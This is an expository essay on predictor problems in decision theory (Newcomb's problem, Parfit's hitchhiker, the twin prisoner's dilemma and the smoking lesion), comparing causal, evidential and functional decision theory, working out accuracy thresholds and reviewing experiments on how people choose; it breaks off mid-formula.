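# Predictor accuracy and policy-dependence in Newcomb's problem, Parfit's hitchhiker and cooperation

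## The decision problems and the theories that disagree about them

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose, given what she believes and wants. In most textbook cases, the facts that settle the outcome have nothing to do with the person choosing. For example, whether it rains doesn't depend on whether she carries an umbrella. In predictor problems, however, somebody has forecast what the agent will do and has fixed part of her payoff based on that forecast, usually before she begins to think about her choice.

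The best known of these is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. Nozick's article set off what the *Journal of Philosophy* called "Newcombmania" (Slate, *Thinking Inside the Boxes*, 2002). Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, counts fifty-seven years of debate without a consensus. The puzzle has held attention for so long because the two standard accounts of rational choice, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), give opposite answers.

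### Acts, policies and expected utility

An *act* is what the agent does on one occasion. A *state* is a way the world might be. An act and a state together determine an *outcome*. The outcome's *utility* is a number that measures how much the agent wants it. The *expected utility* of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome if the agent performs the act.

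*An Opinionated Introduction to Newcombology*, an online essay for beginners, illustrates expected utility with the choice of whether to take an umbrella on a walk. A dry walk is worth 10 without the umbrella and 8 with it, while a wet walk is worth −5 without it and 2 with it. If the chance of rain is 20 per cent, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7, and taking it has 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8, so the walker should leave it at home.

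*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) defines a *policy* as a mapping from observations to actions. For example, an agent's policy might be to take an umbrella if the sky is grey and leave it if the sky is clear. If the agent observes nothing relevant before she chooses, choosing an act is the same as choosing a policy.

One act *dominates* another if it is better in at least one state of the world and worse in none. It dominates strictly if it is better in every state. Dominance is an appealing test because it doesn't require probabilities, but it is easy to misuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he should not study. His mistake is to treat passing as already settled, when studying makes it more likely.

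The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* assigns utilities to the same case. Passing is worth 5 if the student hasn't studied and 1 if she has, while failing is worth −2 if she hasn't and −8 if she has. Not studying is better whether she passes or fails. But if she has a 90 per cent chance of passing when she studies and only 20 per cent when she doesn't, studying has an expected utility of 0.1 and not studying −0.6. Dominance reasoning is therefore reliable only where the states are independent of the acts, and CDT and EDT disagree about what "independent" means.

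### Newcomb's problem

An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000 (K in the table below). The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 (M) or nothing. She may keep the contents of the opaque box alone (*one-boxing*) or of both boxes (*two-boxing*). Earlier, a predictor with a good record examined her and forecast her choice. It put M in the opaque box if it expected her to one-box and left that box empty if it expected her to two-box.

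| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | M = $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | M + K = $1,001,000 | K = $1,000 |

Retellings of Newcomb's problem differ slightly in whether both boxes are opaque and how accurate the predictor is. In Nozick's original, both boxes were opaque and the agent had "enormous confidence" in the predictor, but Nozick gave no accuracy figure. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright 2008) made one box transparent for ease of exposition and gave the predictor a 90 per cent success rate. Yudkowsky and Soares use 99 per cent.

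Neal spells out conditions that most writers leave unsaid. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot look into the future. It fills the boxes before the agent enters the room where she deliberates, and nobody can alter the contents after that. She has ample time to think and is free to change her mind. She knows everything about the arrangement, including the predictor's accuracy, r, but not the forecast. The accuracy is the same for people who take one box and people who take two. She cares only about money, in proportion to the amount, and she plays only once, so she has no reputation to build. The timing condition matters most, because if her deliberation could still influence what the predictor does, one-boxing might help cause the million to be there, and the two theories would no longer have to disagree.

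### The twin and the driver

In the prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin, two agents who cannot communicate must each cooperate or defect. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each receives $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the cooperator receives nothing. Both agents know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations, so each expects the other to make the same choice she does.

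These are the four sums in Newcomb's table, and Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the two problems are the same. In his version of the dilemma, each prisoner may take a transparent box containing a thousand dollars, and each gets a million if and only if the other declines the thousand. Nothing a prisoner does now can affect whether she gets the million. If the condition for the million is instead that a predictor expects her to decline the thousand, the result is Newcomb's problem, so her partner's choice plays the role of the prediction. Lewis added that the prediction could be made before, during or after her choice, provided that the choice has no effect on it.

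In Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, the agent learns the result of the prediction before he acts, unlike in Newcomb's problem. A traveller is dying in the desert when a driver stops and offers to take him to town if he will pay her $1,000 from a cash machine once they arrive. Rescue is worth $1,000,000 to him. She cannot make him pay after the journey, but she is very good at telling whether people mean what they say (99 per cent accurate, in Yudkowsky and Soares's version), and she takes only those she expects to pay. Once he reaches town, he knows he has been rescued and paying only costs him $1,000, so refusing is the best act judged from there. But a traveller whose policy is to refuse will very probably never reach town, so paying is the best policy judged from the desert.

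### Causal, evidential and functional decision theory

In both CDT and EDT, the expected utility of an act A is the sum, over the possible states S, of the probability of S *if the agent does A* multiplied by the utility of doing A in S. The two theories differ on what "if" means in this formula.

EDT reads it as an ordinary conditional probability, the probability of S given the information that the agent does A:

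EDT: value of A = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S)

An act scores well on this rule when it would be good news to learn that one had done it. CDT instead uses the probability of a counterfactual, "if the agent were to do A, S would hold", written A □→ S:

CDT: value of A = Σ P(A □→ S) × u(A, S)

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker suggested this repair in a 1972 letter to Lewis, and Gibbard and Harper (1981) worked it out in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*. On their account, someone weighing a major decision should consider what would happen if he performed each act. Other versions of CDT avoid counterfactuals by building the causal facts into the states, but they agree with this one about Newcomb's problem. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, expresses the contrast between EDT and CDT in notation familiar to statisticians. EDT maximises E(U | A =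 a), the average utility among agents who in fact do a. CDT maximises E(U(a)), the average utility if an outside intervention made every agent do a.

If Newcomb's predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, the expected value of one-boxing under EDT is 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000. The expected value of two-boxing is 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000, so EDT recommends one-boxing. Under CDT, the predictor's accuracy does not affect the comparison. The agent has some degree of confidence p that the million is in the box, and p is the same whichever act she considers because her act cannot change the contents. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for any value of p, so CDT recommends two-boxing. At p = 0.5, for example, the figures are $500,000 and $501,000. The same reasoning leads a follower of CDT to defect against her twin and a follower of EDT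 to cooperate.

Under functional decision theory (FDT), a newer theory, an agent chooses whichever output of her decision function would be best, taking into account everything that depends on that output, including a predictor's forecast. FDT belongs to a family called the timeless theories, along with timeless and updateless decision theory. These theories let an earlier prediction vary with a later choice. An FDT agent one-boxes and cooperates with her twin, as an EDT agent does. She also pays the driver after reaching town, which neither a CDT agent nor an EDT agent would do, according to Yudkowsky and Soares.

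### The two classic arguments

The case for two-boxing is the dominance argument. The money is already in the opaque box or it isn't. If it is, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking one yields $1,000,000. If it isn't, taking both yields $1,000 and taking one yields nothing. Two-boxing gains $1,000 either way. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* strengthens this argument by imagining a friend who has seen inside the box and wants the agent to do well. She would advise taking both boxes whatever she saw, and because the agent knows this in advance, the agent hardly needs to hear the advice before following it.

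A one-boxer can object that the dominance argument for two-boxing depends on how the table is drawn. Schmidtz and Wright draw a second table for the same problem, with the columns "the predictor is correct" and "the predictor is mistaken". In this table, one-boxing pays $1,000,000 if the predictor is correct and nothing if it is mistaken, while two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, so neither act dominates. If the predictor has a 90 per cent chance of being correct, the agent seems to face a choice between a probable $1,000,000 and a probable $1,000.

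The two tables contain the same facts, so the choice between them depends on whether the states must be probabilistically or causally independent of the act. Whether the predictor is correct is probabilistically independent of the act, since the chance is 90 per cent whatever the agent does. But it is not causally independent, because the forecast is already fixed and her choice settles whether it turns out right. The presence of the money is causally independent of the act but probabilistically tied to it. Followers of EDT require probabilistic independence and so accept the second table, while followers of CDT require causal independence and accept the first.

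Nozick used an example to show why causal independence might be the kind that matters. In Schmidtz and Wright's retelling, Joe knows that his father was either Stu, who died of a heritable disease, or Tom, who did not have it. The disease is genetically linked to an inclination toward academic work. Joe would prefer to be an academic, but he reasons that if he goes into athletics, he is less likely to be Stu's son and so less likely to fall ill. Nozick thought it would be wild to choose a career on that basis, because nothing Joe does now can affect who his father was. If he is right, a probabilistic link between an act and a good state is sometimes no reason to act. Two-boxers hold that Newcomb's problem is another such case. One-boxers have to find a relevant difference between a gene and a predictor, or accept that Joe has reason to choose athletics.

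One-boxers argue mainly from results. They nearly always leave with a million dollars, while two-boxers nearly always leave with a thousand. At 90 per cent accuracy, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000, as computed above. *An Opinionated Introduction to Newcombology* gives the popular form of the challenge, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?", and asks which group the reader would rather belong to. If an agent wants only money, one-boxers argue, it is strange to say that the choice that goes with having so much more of it is irrational.

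Two-boxers accept that one-boxers win more on average, but deny that average winnings measure how well someone chooses. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out on their behalf that people who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but buying a business-class ticket doesn't make anyone rich. On this view, the successful one-boxer was lucky to be offered a choice between $1,001,000 and $1,000,000, and she took the smaller sum. The usual summary is that the predictor rewards irrationality. One-boxers reply that a choice that predictably brings a penalty is not rational. Part of the problem, according to Sjölander, is that writers often claim that one theory outperforms another without defining what it means for a theory to perform well.

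Both arguments take the predictor as given, and the standard story assumes a lot about it. We need to know how accurate it must be before the theories disagree, and whether its forecast depends on the agent's way of deciding, as a twin's choice might, or only on a trait correlated with her choice, like Joe's parentage. It also matters what the agent has already seen. An EDT agent who could look into the opaque box would take both boxes whatever she found, as two-boxers do, and the hitchhiker in town is in much the same position. Finally, every version assumes that the predictor keeps its word, which leaves open what the agent should do if it might be lying. Yudkowsky and Soares write only that it "claims" to have filled the box according to its forecast, while the *Opinionated Introduction* stipulates that the agent has good evidence of its honesty.

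## How accurate a predictor has to be

Most versions of Newcomb's problem make the predictor right at least nine times in ten. With the usual sums in the boxes, EDT recommends one-boxing even when the predictor is barely better than a coin toss, while CDT recommends two-boxing.

### The threshold

Let q1 be the probability that the predictor forecasts one-boxing for an agent who does one-box. Let q2 be the probability that it forecasts one-boxing for an agent who in fact two-boxes. A one-boxer finds the million (M) with probability q1 and otherwise gets nothing, so one-boxers average q1 × M. A two-boxer finds it with probability q2 and has the thousand (K) in any case, so two-boxers average q2 × M + K. One-boxers therefore do better on average when

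(q1 − q2) × M > K

The *rate difference*, q1 − q2, is how much more often one-boxers find the million than two-boxers do. It has to exceed K/M, which is only 0.001 in the standard problem.

If the predictor has the same accuracy, r, with both kinds of agent, then q1 = r and q2 = 1 − r. The rate difference is 2r − 1, and the condition becomes

r > 1/2 + K/(2M)

With the usual sums, the threshold is 0.5005, the figure Neal gives. Some writers make M only ten times K, which raises the threshold to 0.55. The table shows the average returns at several accuracies.

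| Accuracy (r) | Average for one-boxers | Average for two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 0.6 | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

At r = 0.5 the predictor does no better than chance, and the average payoffs of one-boxers and two-boxers differ only by the $1,000 in the transparent box. The same condition applies to the prisoner's dilemma against a twin. Parfit's hitchhiker and games in which both players predict have their own thresholds.

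Raising K relative to M raises the threshold. According to Slate, Nozick came to think that both arguments deserved some weight, because people switch sides when the sums change. He expected even resolute two-boxers to take one box if the transparent box held only $1, and nearly all one-boxers to take both if it held $900,000. He concluded that nobody is completely confident in either argument. That seems right about two-boxers who switch, since CDT favours taking both boxes even when the gain is only $1. But one-boxers who switch may still be fully confident in their argument. With $900,000 in the transparent box, the threshold is 0.95, so a follower of EDT who thinks the predictor is 90 per cent accurate should take both boxes. If she thinks it is 99 per cent accurate, she should still take one, for an average of $990,000 rather than $910,000.

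Many readers of *Scientific American* worked out the 0.5005 figure for themselves after the columnist Martin Gardner described the problem in 1973. Gardner, in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, printed Nozick's comments on their letters the following year. Nozick pointed out that the figure assumes that utility is proportional to money. If it isn't, and the utility of getting nothing is zero, the threshold is

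r > u(M + K) / [u(M) + u(M + K) − u(K)]

For someone whose utility grows with the square root of the money, the threshold is about 0.508, slightly higher than before because the first thousand dollars now counts for more. One of the letter writers, the political scientist William Riker, suggested that one-boxers and two-boxers just have different utility curves. Nozick replied that people who disagree about Newcomb's problem may make identical choices between the ordinary gambles one would use to measure those curves.

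CDT has no such threshold. It puts two-boxing ahead by K for any value of p, the agent's confidence that the million is in the box, and r does not enter the comparison. Accuracy can still affect p, because an agent with a view about what she is likely to do can infer something about the forecast. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that she will one-box. With a predictor that is 90 per cent accurate, p is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so one-boxing is worth $180,000 and two-boxing $181,000. With a predictor that is 99 per cent accurate, p falls to 0.108, and the values fall to $108,000 and $109,000.

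In a letter to Gardner, the economist William Bamberger explained why a two-boxer can disregard the averages in the table above. He argued that the one-boxer calculates the average payoffs of two groups of people, when she should calculate the alternative payoffs open to one person. Nozick thought this identified the disagreement but did not settle it, because the two sides differ over which probabilities a person should use to calculate her own payoffs.

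### Accuracy and the rate difference

A single accuracy figure can replace the rate difference only if the predictor is equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers. Suppose that 99 per cent of people one-box and the predictor forecasts one-boxing for everybody. It is right 99 per cent of the time, but q1 and q2 are both 1, so the rate difference is zero. Every opaque box holds the million, so one-boxers leave with $1,000,000 and two-boxers with $1,001,000. EDT therefore recommends two-boxing, as CDT does.

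Slate makes a similar observation about Gardner's readers, who favoured one box by about five to two. An ordinary person could have predicted their choices with better than 70 per cent accuracy by always forecasting one-boxing. This was meant to show that the predictor needn't be extraordinary. But a forecaster who used that method would give nobody a reason to one-box, even though 70 per cent is far above the 0.5005 threshold.

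Levi (1975), in *Newcomb's many problems*, raised an objection based on this gap. As Neal reports it, Levi took "highly accurate" to mean that the overall probability of a correct forecast is close to 1, but EDT needs the probability of each forecast *given each act*. If far more people choose one act than the other, a high overall accuracy doesn't fix those probabilities, so Levi concluded that the problem as usually stated has no determinate solution. Neal answers with his condition that accuracy be the same for both acts. He thinks this is the natural reading, because it describes the predictor's skill and doesn't depend on how many people choose each act.

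Stating how often each forecast comes true would not meet Levi's objection either. Suppose 990 participants one-box and 10 two-box, and the predictor forecasts two-boxing for only one of the ten two-boxers and one-boxing for everyone else. Its two-boxing forecast is right, and its one-boxing forecasts are right 99.1 per cent of the time. Yet it wrongly forecasts one-boxing for nine of the ten two-boxers, so q2 is 0.9 and the rate difference is 0.1. Two-boxers average $901,000 and one-boxers $1,000,000. EDT still recommends one-boxing, because 0.1 is well above 0.001, but the advantage is $99,000 rather than the $979,000 that an agent would calculate if she took 99 per cent to be the accuracy for both acts. If M were only five times K, EDT would recommend two-boxing.

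### Near-certainty, 90 per cent and perfection

Nozick called it crucial to the puzzle that the predictor be almost certain to be correct. He presumed that if its accuracy were only 0.6, "each of us would choose to take what is in both boxes". Neal expects that many people would take one box even then. At that accuracy, taking one box yields an average of $600,000 and taking both yields $401,000, which gives an evidential reasoner a strong incentive to take one.

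In practice, most later writers have sided with Neal. He lists several who, like Schmidtz and Wright, set the accuracy at 90 per cent, including the philosophers Arif Ahmed, Frank Arntzenius and Dmitri Gallow. Ahmed and Huw Price use 95 per cent when they argue that one-boxing has the higher average return. Neal points out that their argument would apply equally to a predictor that is right 51 per cent of the time, where one-boxers average $510,000 and two-boxers $491,000. Anyone who accepts the argument at 95 per cent but not at 51 per cent must be relying on something besides average returns.

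High accuracy does make it harder for an agent to think that the figure doesn't apply to her. If a predictor is right about 90 per cent of people, she might suspect that she is among the other 10 per cent, perhaps because it overlooks some unusual trait of hers. Neal says that this is harder to believe at 99.99 per cent. The r in the formula has to be the agent's own probability that the forecast about *her* is correct, given everything she knows about herself. Whether a published success rate gives her that probability depends on how the predictor works.

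If r is exactly 1, a one-boxer is certain to get $1,000,000 and a two-boxer $1,000. Both theories' calculations work as they do for lower values of r. For EDT, the advantage of one-boxing rises smoothly, from $979,000 at r = 0.99 to $999,000 at r = 1. In Gibbard and Harper's version of CDT, an agent would still get $1,000 more by taking both boxes than by taking one, even though she is certain that a two-boxer finds the opaque box empty. The dominance argument looks strange when r is 1, because it compares each certain result with one that the agent is sure will not occur.

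Neal leaves perfect prediction out of his analysis because he doesn't see how it is possible in the real world. He adds that even if it were physically possible, a participant could hardly be absolutely certain that her predictor was perfect. He does consider nearly perfect predictors, and argues that they would have to simulate the agent's thoughts, which changes the problem in ways that the number r does not capture.

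### Choosing at random

So far the agent has either one-boxed or two-boxed. She could instead toss a coin, or one-box with some other probability she has chosen. To rule this out, Nozick stipulated in his original statement of the problem, and again in Gardner's column, that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it predicts that she will base her choice on a random event.

Neal sees no good reason to penalise randomising. He says it would be odd to leave the box empty for anyone whose reasoning involved logarithms, and similarly odd to penalise a strategy that people commonly use in games. But he shows that randomising complicates the idea of a fixed accuracy. In his example, half the participants one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell the two groups apart perfectly but can't foresee the outcome of any individual's random choice.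 It predicts one-boxing for everyone in the first group and two-boxing for everyone in the second. Its accuracy is then 0.8, both among the people who one-box and among those who two-box.

A participant who has decided to one-box with probability 0.8 can work out that the predictor forecast one-boxing and put the million in the box. The forecast is correct exactly when her random choice comes out as one box, so the predictor still has a 0.8 probability of being right. But the rate difference is zero, because the million is there whichever choice she makes.

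Randomising can therefore pay better than one-boxing. Members of the first group average $1,000,200, since they always find the million and take the extra thousand one time in five, while an agent certain to one-box gets at most $1,000,000. Members of the second group average $800. A participant who understood this predictor would choose one box with a probability just high enough to be classed as a one-boxer. Nozick's penalty stops that strategy from working if the predictor can detect it.

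Neal also mentions a gentler rule, from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. If the predictor forecasts that the agent will one-box with probability p, it puts the million in the box with probability p. When the forecast is correct, the agent receives p × M + (1 − p) × K on average. This is greatest at p = 1, so EDT again recommends one-boxing with certainty. CDT recommends p = 0, because it treats the contents as fixed. The theories still conflict, even though a predictor that follows this rule may be right only half the time about an agent who tosses a fair coin.

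### An agent whose probabilities the predictor can read

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) used a predictor of this kind in a computer experiment, reported in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. They built a program that selects a policy and collects rewards over repeated trials. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of choice for agents that can't assign meaningful probabilities to all the hypotheses they take seriously. Such an agent rates each policy by its expected reward under the least favourable hypothesis and picks the highest-rated one.

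In the Newcomb trials, a policy was a probability p of one-boxing, and the predictor had an accuracy α between 0.5 and 1. It forecast one-boxing with probability

p × (2α − 1) + 0.5 × (2 − 2α)

This is equivalent to a predictor that matches the agent's own rate of one-boxing with probability 2α − 1 and otherwise tosses a fair coin. At α = 1 it forecasts one-boxing exactly as often as the agent one-boxes, and at α = 0.5 its forecast doesn't depend on the agent. For an agent that always one-boxes or always two-boxes, α equals r. The larger reward was ten times the smaller.

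| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | 10 | 0 |
| Agent two-boxes | 11 | 1 |

The agent's expected reward is ten times the probability of a one-boxing forecast, plus 1 for each time it two-boxes. Substituting the formula gives

11 − 10α + p × (20α − 11)

This rises with p when α is above 0.55 and falls with p when α is below it, so the best policy is to always one-box above 0.55 and always two-box below it. At exactly 0.55, every policy yields 5.5. Aryal and colleagues averaged their results over 1,000 episodes and found that the program consistently picked the best policy, switching at 0.55 as the formula predicts.

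The experiment confirms the arithmetic more than it tests a theory of choice. The program started with the reward table and the predictor's accuracy, so it didn't have to learn either. Aryal and colleagues describe it as outperforming agents that follow classical decision theories, but they did not run a CDT or an EDT agent. They say that EDT also one-boxes here, but object that it gets the right answer for the wrong reason and can go wrong in similar problems.

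A defender of CDT could also question whether this was Newcomb's problem. The program settled on a policy and passed it to the simulated environment, where the predictor read it. If the agent's choice is the policy, then that choice causally affects the prediction, and CDT would also recommend one-boxing when the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55.

### What people choose

Of the first 148 letters that Gardner's readers sent in about Newcomb's problem, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both. The other writers proposed ways to cheat or rejected the problem as impossible. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* cites a later count of 652 responses, in which 74 per cent favoured one box. Professional philosophers lean the other way. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 40 per cent accepted or leaned towards two-boxing and 31 per cent towards one-boxing. These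 are opinions about a famous puzzle, often from people who had just read the arguments for each side.

*Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, reports an experiment that gave people an actual choice. The 40 participants spent most of a session answering several dozen questions about prisoner's dilemmas. The experimenters then told them that a program developed at MIT had analysed their answers and predicted their preference in one last problem. Box A held 20 points, and Box B held either 250 points or nothing. The experimenters added that 92 per cent of earlier participants who chose only Box B had found 250 points in it, compared with 17 per cent of those who chose both boxes. Sixty-five per cent took only Box B.

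Shafir and Tversky's instructions are unusual in stating q1 and q2 directly. The difference between the two rates was 0.75, and with these payoffs EDT recommends taking one box whenever the difference exceeds 20/250, or 0.08. On the stated figures, one-boxers could expect 230 points and two-boxers 62.5, but about a third of the participants took both boxes.

The program did not exist. Neal adds that the stakes were only around a dollar and that participants had little time to think, so they may not have been trying hard to maximise their winnings. Shafir and Tversky did report that a simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70 per cent of one-boxers and 71 per cent of two-boxers. Neal thinks these figures are probably too high, since they chose the rule using the same 40 people they tested it on. Even so, a real predictor could be well below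 70 per cent accurate and still exceed the threshold for those payoffs, which is 54 per cent.

Shafir and Tversky attributed one-boxing to "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if their choice could influence a settled fact without believing that it can. They had seen something similar in the prisoner's dilemmas, where some participants cooperated when they didn't know the other player's choice but would have defected if they had known it, whatever it was.

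*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two further experiments, which suggest that the wording of the problem strongly affects people's choices. In both, a game show offered participants $1,000, which they could take or refuse. A machine had already transferred $1,000,000 to their bank account if it had predicted that they would refuse. It had made two million predictions without a mistake. The choice was hypothetical, and the researchers kept only the participants who passed attention and comprehension checks. In the first experiment, 84 of 99 people refused the $1,000, the equivalent of one-boxing. In the second, only 31 of 92 did, so 66 per cent were two-boxers.

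The machine's record was the same in both experiments, so accuracy can't explain the reversal. The researchers had made three changes for the second experiment. They added a sentence saying that the machine gathered its information before the show, to discourage the idea that the choice could retroactively affect the prediction. They asked participants what they would receive in all four cells of the table, where the first experiment had asked only about the two in which the machine was right. They also recruited from a different website. The researchers suspect that the questions mattered most, because Shafir and Tversky had included a similar explanation of the prediction and still found a majority for one box. But they made all three changes at once, and each experiment excluded about 71 per cent of its participants, so the cause remains uncertain.

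The same experiments tested causal decision theorists' usual claim that a two-boxer would be glad to *learn* that she had one-boxed, since that would mean she was almost certainly rich, even though she has no reason to *choose* one-boxing. The researchers asked participants to imagine waking up with no memory of their decision and to say which choice they would prefer to have made. In the second experiment, 56 of the 61 two-boxers preferred to learn that they had two-boxed. Ordinary two-boxers do not seem to separate good news from good choices as the theory does.

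The largest of these studies, *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026), gave no accuracy figure. Its four experiments had 1,305 participants. Box A held $1, and Box B was said to hold $3 if an AI system had predicted one-boxing and nothing if it had predicted two-boxing, but no system actually made predictions. In a comparison condition, a random device decided what went into Box B. In the first experiment, 41 per cent of participants one-boxed with the AI and 26 per cent with the random device. In the second, 42 to 45 per cent one-boxed with the AI and 15 per cent with the random device.

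One-boxing with the random device is a useful baseline, because neither EDT nor CDT recommends it, so some of these choices must reflect confusion or indifference. Naito and Shirado interpret the extra one-boxing with the AI as evidential reasoning, but participants' beliefs about accuracy fit that interpretation poorly. With $1 and $3 at stake, one-boxing has the higher average return only if r exceeds two thirds. After choosing, participants in the second experiment estimated the AI's accuracy at about 62 or 63 per cent on average. At 62 per cent, one-boxing is worth $1.86 and two-boxing $2.14. One-boxers and two-boxers also gave similar estimates, so disagreement about the predictor's accuracy was not the main reason they chose differently. Their choices were also not associated with their beliefs about free will or determinism.

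None of these three studies varied the stated accuracy, so it remains open whether Nozick or Neal was right about what people would do at 0.6. Naito and Shirado did vary what participants saw of the predictor's record. In their last experiment, 201 people played five rounds and learned the prediction after each one. The "AI" predicted one-boxing every time for some participants and two-boxing every time for the others. In the second group, one-boxing declined over the rounds, but 31 per cent still took one box in the last round, after seeing that prediction four times.

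As people adjusted to the forecasts, the system's overall accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent, although its method never changed. Within each group, it made the same forecast for one-boxers and two-boxers, so the rate difference was zero in every round.

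## When a prediction depends on the agent's policy

The rate difference measures how closely the predictions follow the choices, but two different arrangements can produce the same figure. In one, a predictor has worked out how the agent decides. In the other, an earlier condition, such as a gene, has influenced both her choice and her payoff, without anyone trying to predict the choice. EDT and CDT each give the same advice in both arrangements. FDT recommends one-boxing when there is a predictor, but taking the extra $1,000 when the link is only a correlation.

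### The smoking lesion

The usual example of a mere correlation is the smoking lesion problem, which comes from the philosopher Brian Skyrms (1980). In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, smokers get lung cancer more often than other people, but smoking doesn't cause it. An arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives them a 99 per cent chance of a fatal cancer, compared with 1 per cent for people without it. The agent can't find out whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000.

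Apart from the labels, this is Newcomb's problem.

| Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|
| Taking one box | Refraining |
| Taking both boxes | Smoking |
| A disposition to one-box | No lesion |
| A disposition to two-box | The lesion |
| A million in the opaque box | Survival |
| An empty opaque box | Death from cancer |
| The extra $1,000 | The pleasure of smoking |

The story gives the chance of cancer for people with the lesion, but an EDT agent needs the chance for people who smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares make the two chances equal by having the agent treat smoking as a sure sign of the lesion and refraining as a sure sign of its absence. Under EDT, refraining is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and smoking is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. One-boxing and two-boxing, respectively, have the same values when the predictor is 99 per cent accurate, so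 an EDT agent who one-boxes also refrains. A looser link between smoking and the lesion would reduce the difference in cancer rates between smokers and non-smokers, but an EDT agent would still refrain as long as that difference stayed above 0.001.

Under CDT, the agent's act cannot change her chance of survival. Smoking is worth $1,000 more than not smoking whatever that chance is, so she smokes, just as she two-boxes in Newcomb's problem.

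Causal decision theorists use the parallel between Newcomb's problem and the smoking problem to argue for two-boxing, much as Nozick used the story of Joe, who hoped to avoid a heritable disease by choosing athletics. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Gibbard and Harper held that a rational agent must, to be consistent, either two-box and smoke or one-box and refrain from smoking. Yet an agent who one-boxed and smoked would seem to do best across the two problems.

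Yudkowsky argued in 2010 that Newcomb's problem differs from the smoking problem in a way that matters. A CDT agent would eagerly accept a binding commitment to one-box if it took effect before the predictor made its forecast, because it would greatly raise her chance of getting the million. She would reject a binding commitment not to smoke, even if it took effect before any cancer developed, because it would do nothing for her health.

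A two-boxer can accept all of this and say that an early commitment helps because it comes before the forecast, while one made once the boxes are full or empty comes too late. But the example does show that the forecast, unlike the lesion, depends on how the agent will choose. One-boxers and two-boxers still disagree about whether that difference should matter after the predictor has left.

### Two calculators

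Yudkowsky and Soares explain the difference with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Someone who sees one display 7336 can be fairly sure the other will too. The calculators agree because they are computing the same sum, although neither affects the other and their designs may be quite different.

When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of both *subjunctively depends* on that function. If the function had a different output, both systems would behave differently. Their agreement doesn't require a common cause. All calculators on Earth share some history, but a calculator built by aliens who had discovered arithmetic independently would give the same answers.

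Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator there displays, her note depends on the calculator both causally and subjunctively. Correlation alone is not enough for subjunctive dependence. If the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, replacing the Paris calculator with a green one would not change the colour of the one in Tokyo.

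In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has a representation of the agent, such as a mental picture, notes or a computer simulation. If the representation is good, its output matches her decision for the same reason that two calculators agree on the same sum. Errors weaken this dependence but don't remove it, much as a calculator that occasionally malfunctions is still evidence of what another will display. Cancer, by contrast, isn't caused by a prediction of whether the agent will smoke.

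A prediction can depend on the agent's policy even if the predictor doesn't run an exact copy of her reasoning. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) gives the example of a predictor who looks up the agent's location in a reliable appointment book. If the book lists "Damascus" because her decision procedure outputs "stay", its contents depend on that procedure. Levinstein and Soares don't extend this to a predictor who uses only her eye colour, however well eye colour correlates with people's choices.

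This also explains why people call these theories *timeless*. The sum of 6288 and 1048 was 7336 before anyone built a calculator, and a calculator that displays 7336 today does not cause yesterday's calculator to display it. In the same way, a prediction made before the agent was born can depend on the output of her decision function. The prediction and the act both depend on that output, which isn't an event in time, so they can vary together without any influence travelling backwards.

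### Intervening on the act or on the function

CDT and FDT can both use a *causal graph*, in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it influences. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined an operation on such graphs called *do*. Applying do(Act = a) sets the act to a, recalculates everything downstream of it and leaves everything else alone. Sjölander describes the same procedure as deleting the equation that normally determines the act and replacing the act with a fixed value in the other equations. In the smoking lesion problem, setting a person's smoking status this way doesn't change her lesion status, because the lesion isn't downstream of smoking.

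In Yudkowsky and Soares's notation, V is the utility of the outcome, x is what the agent has observed, P is her probabilities, G is her graph and E is an expected value. The two rules are

CDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

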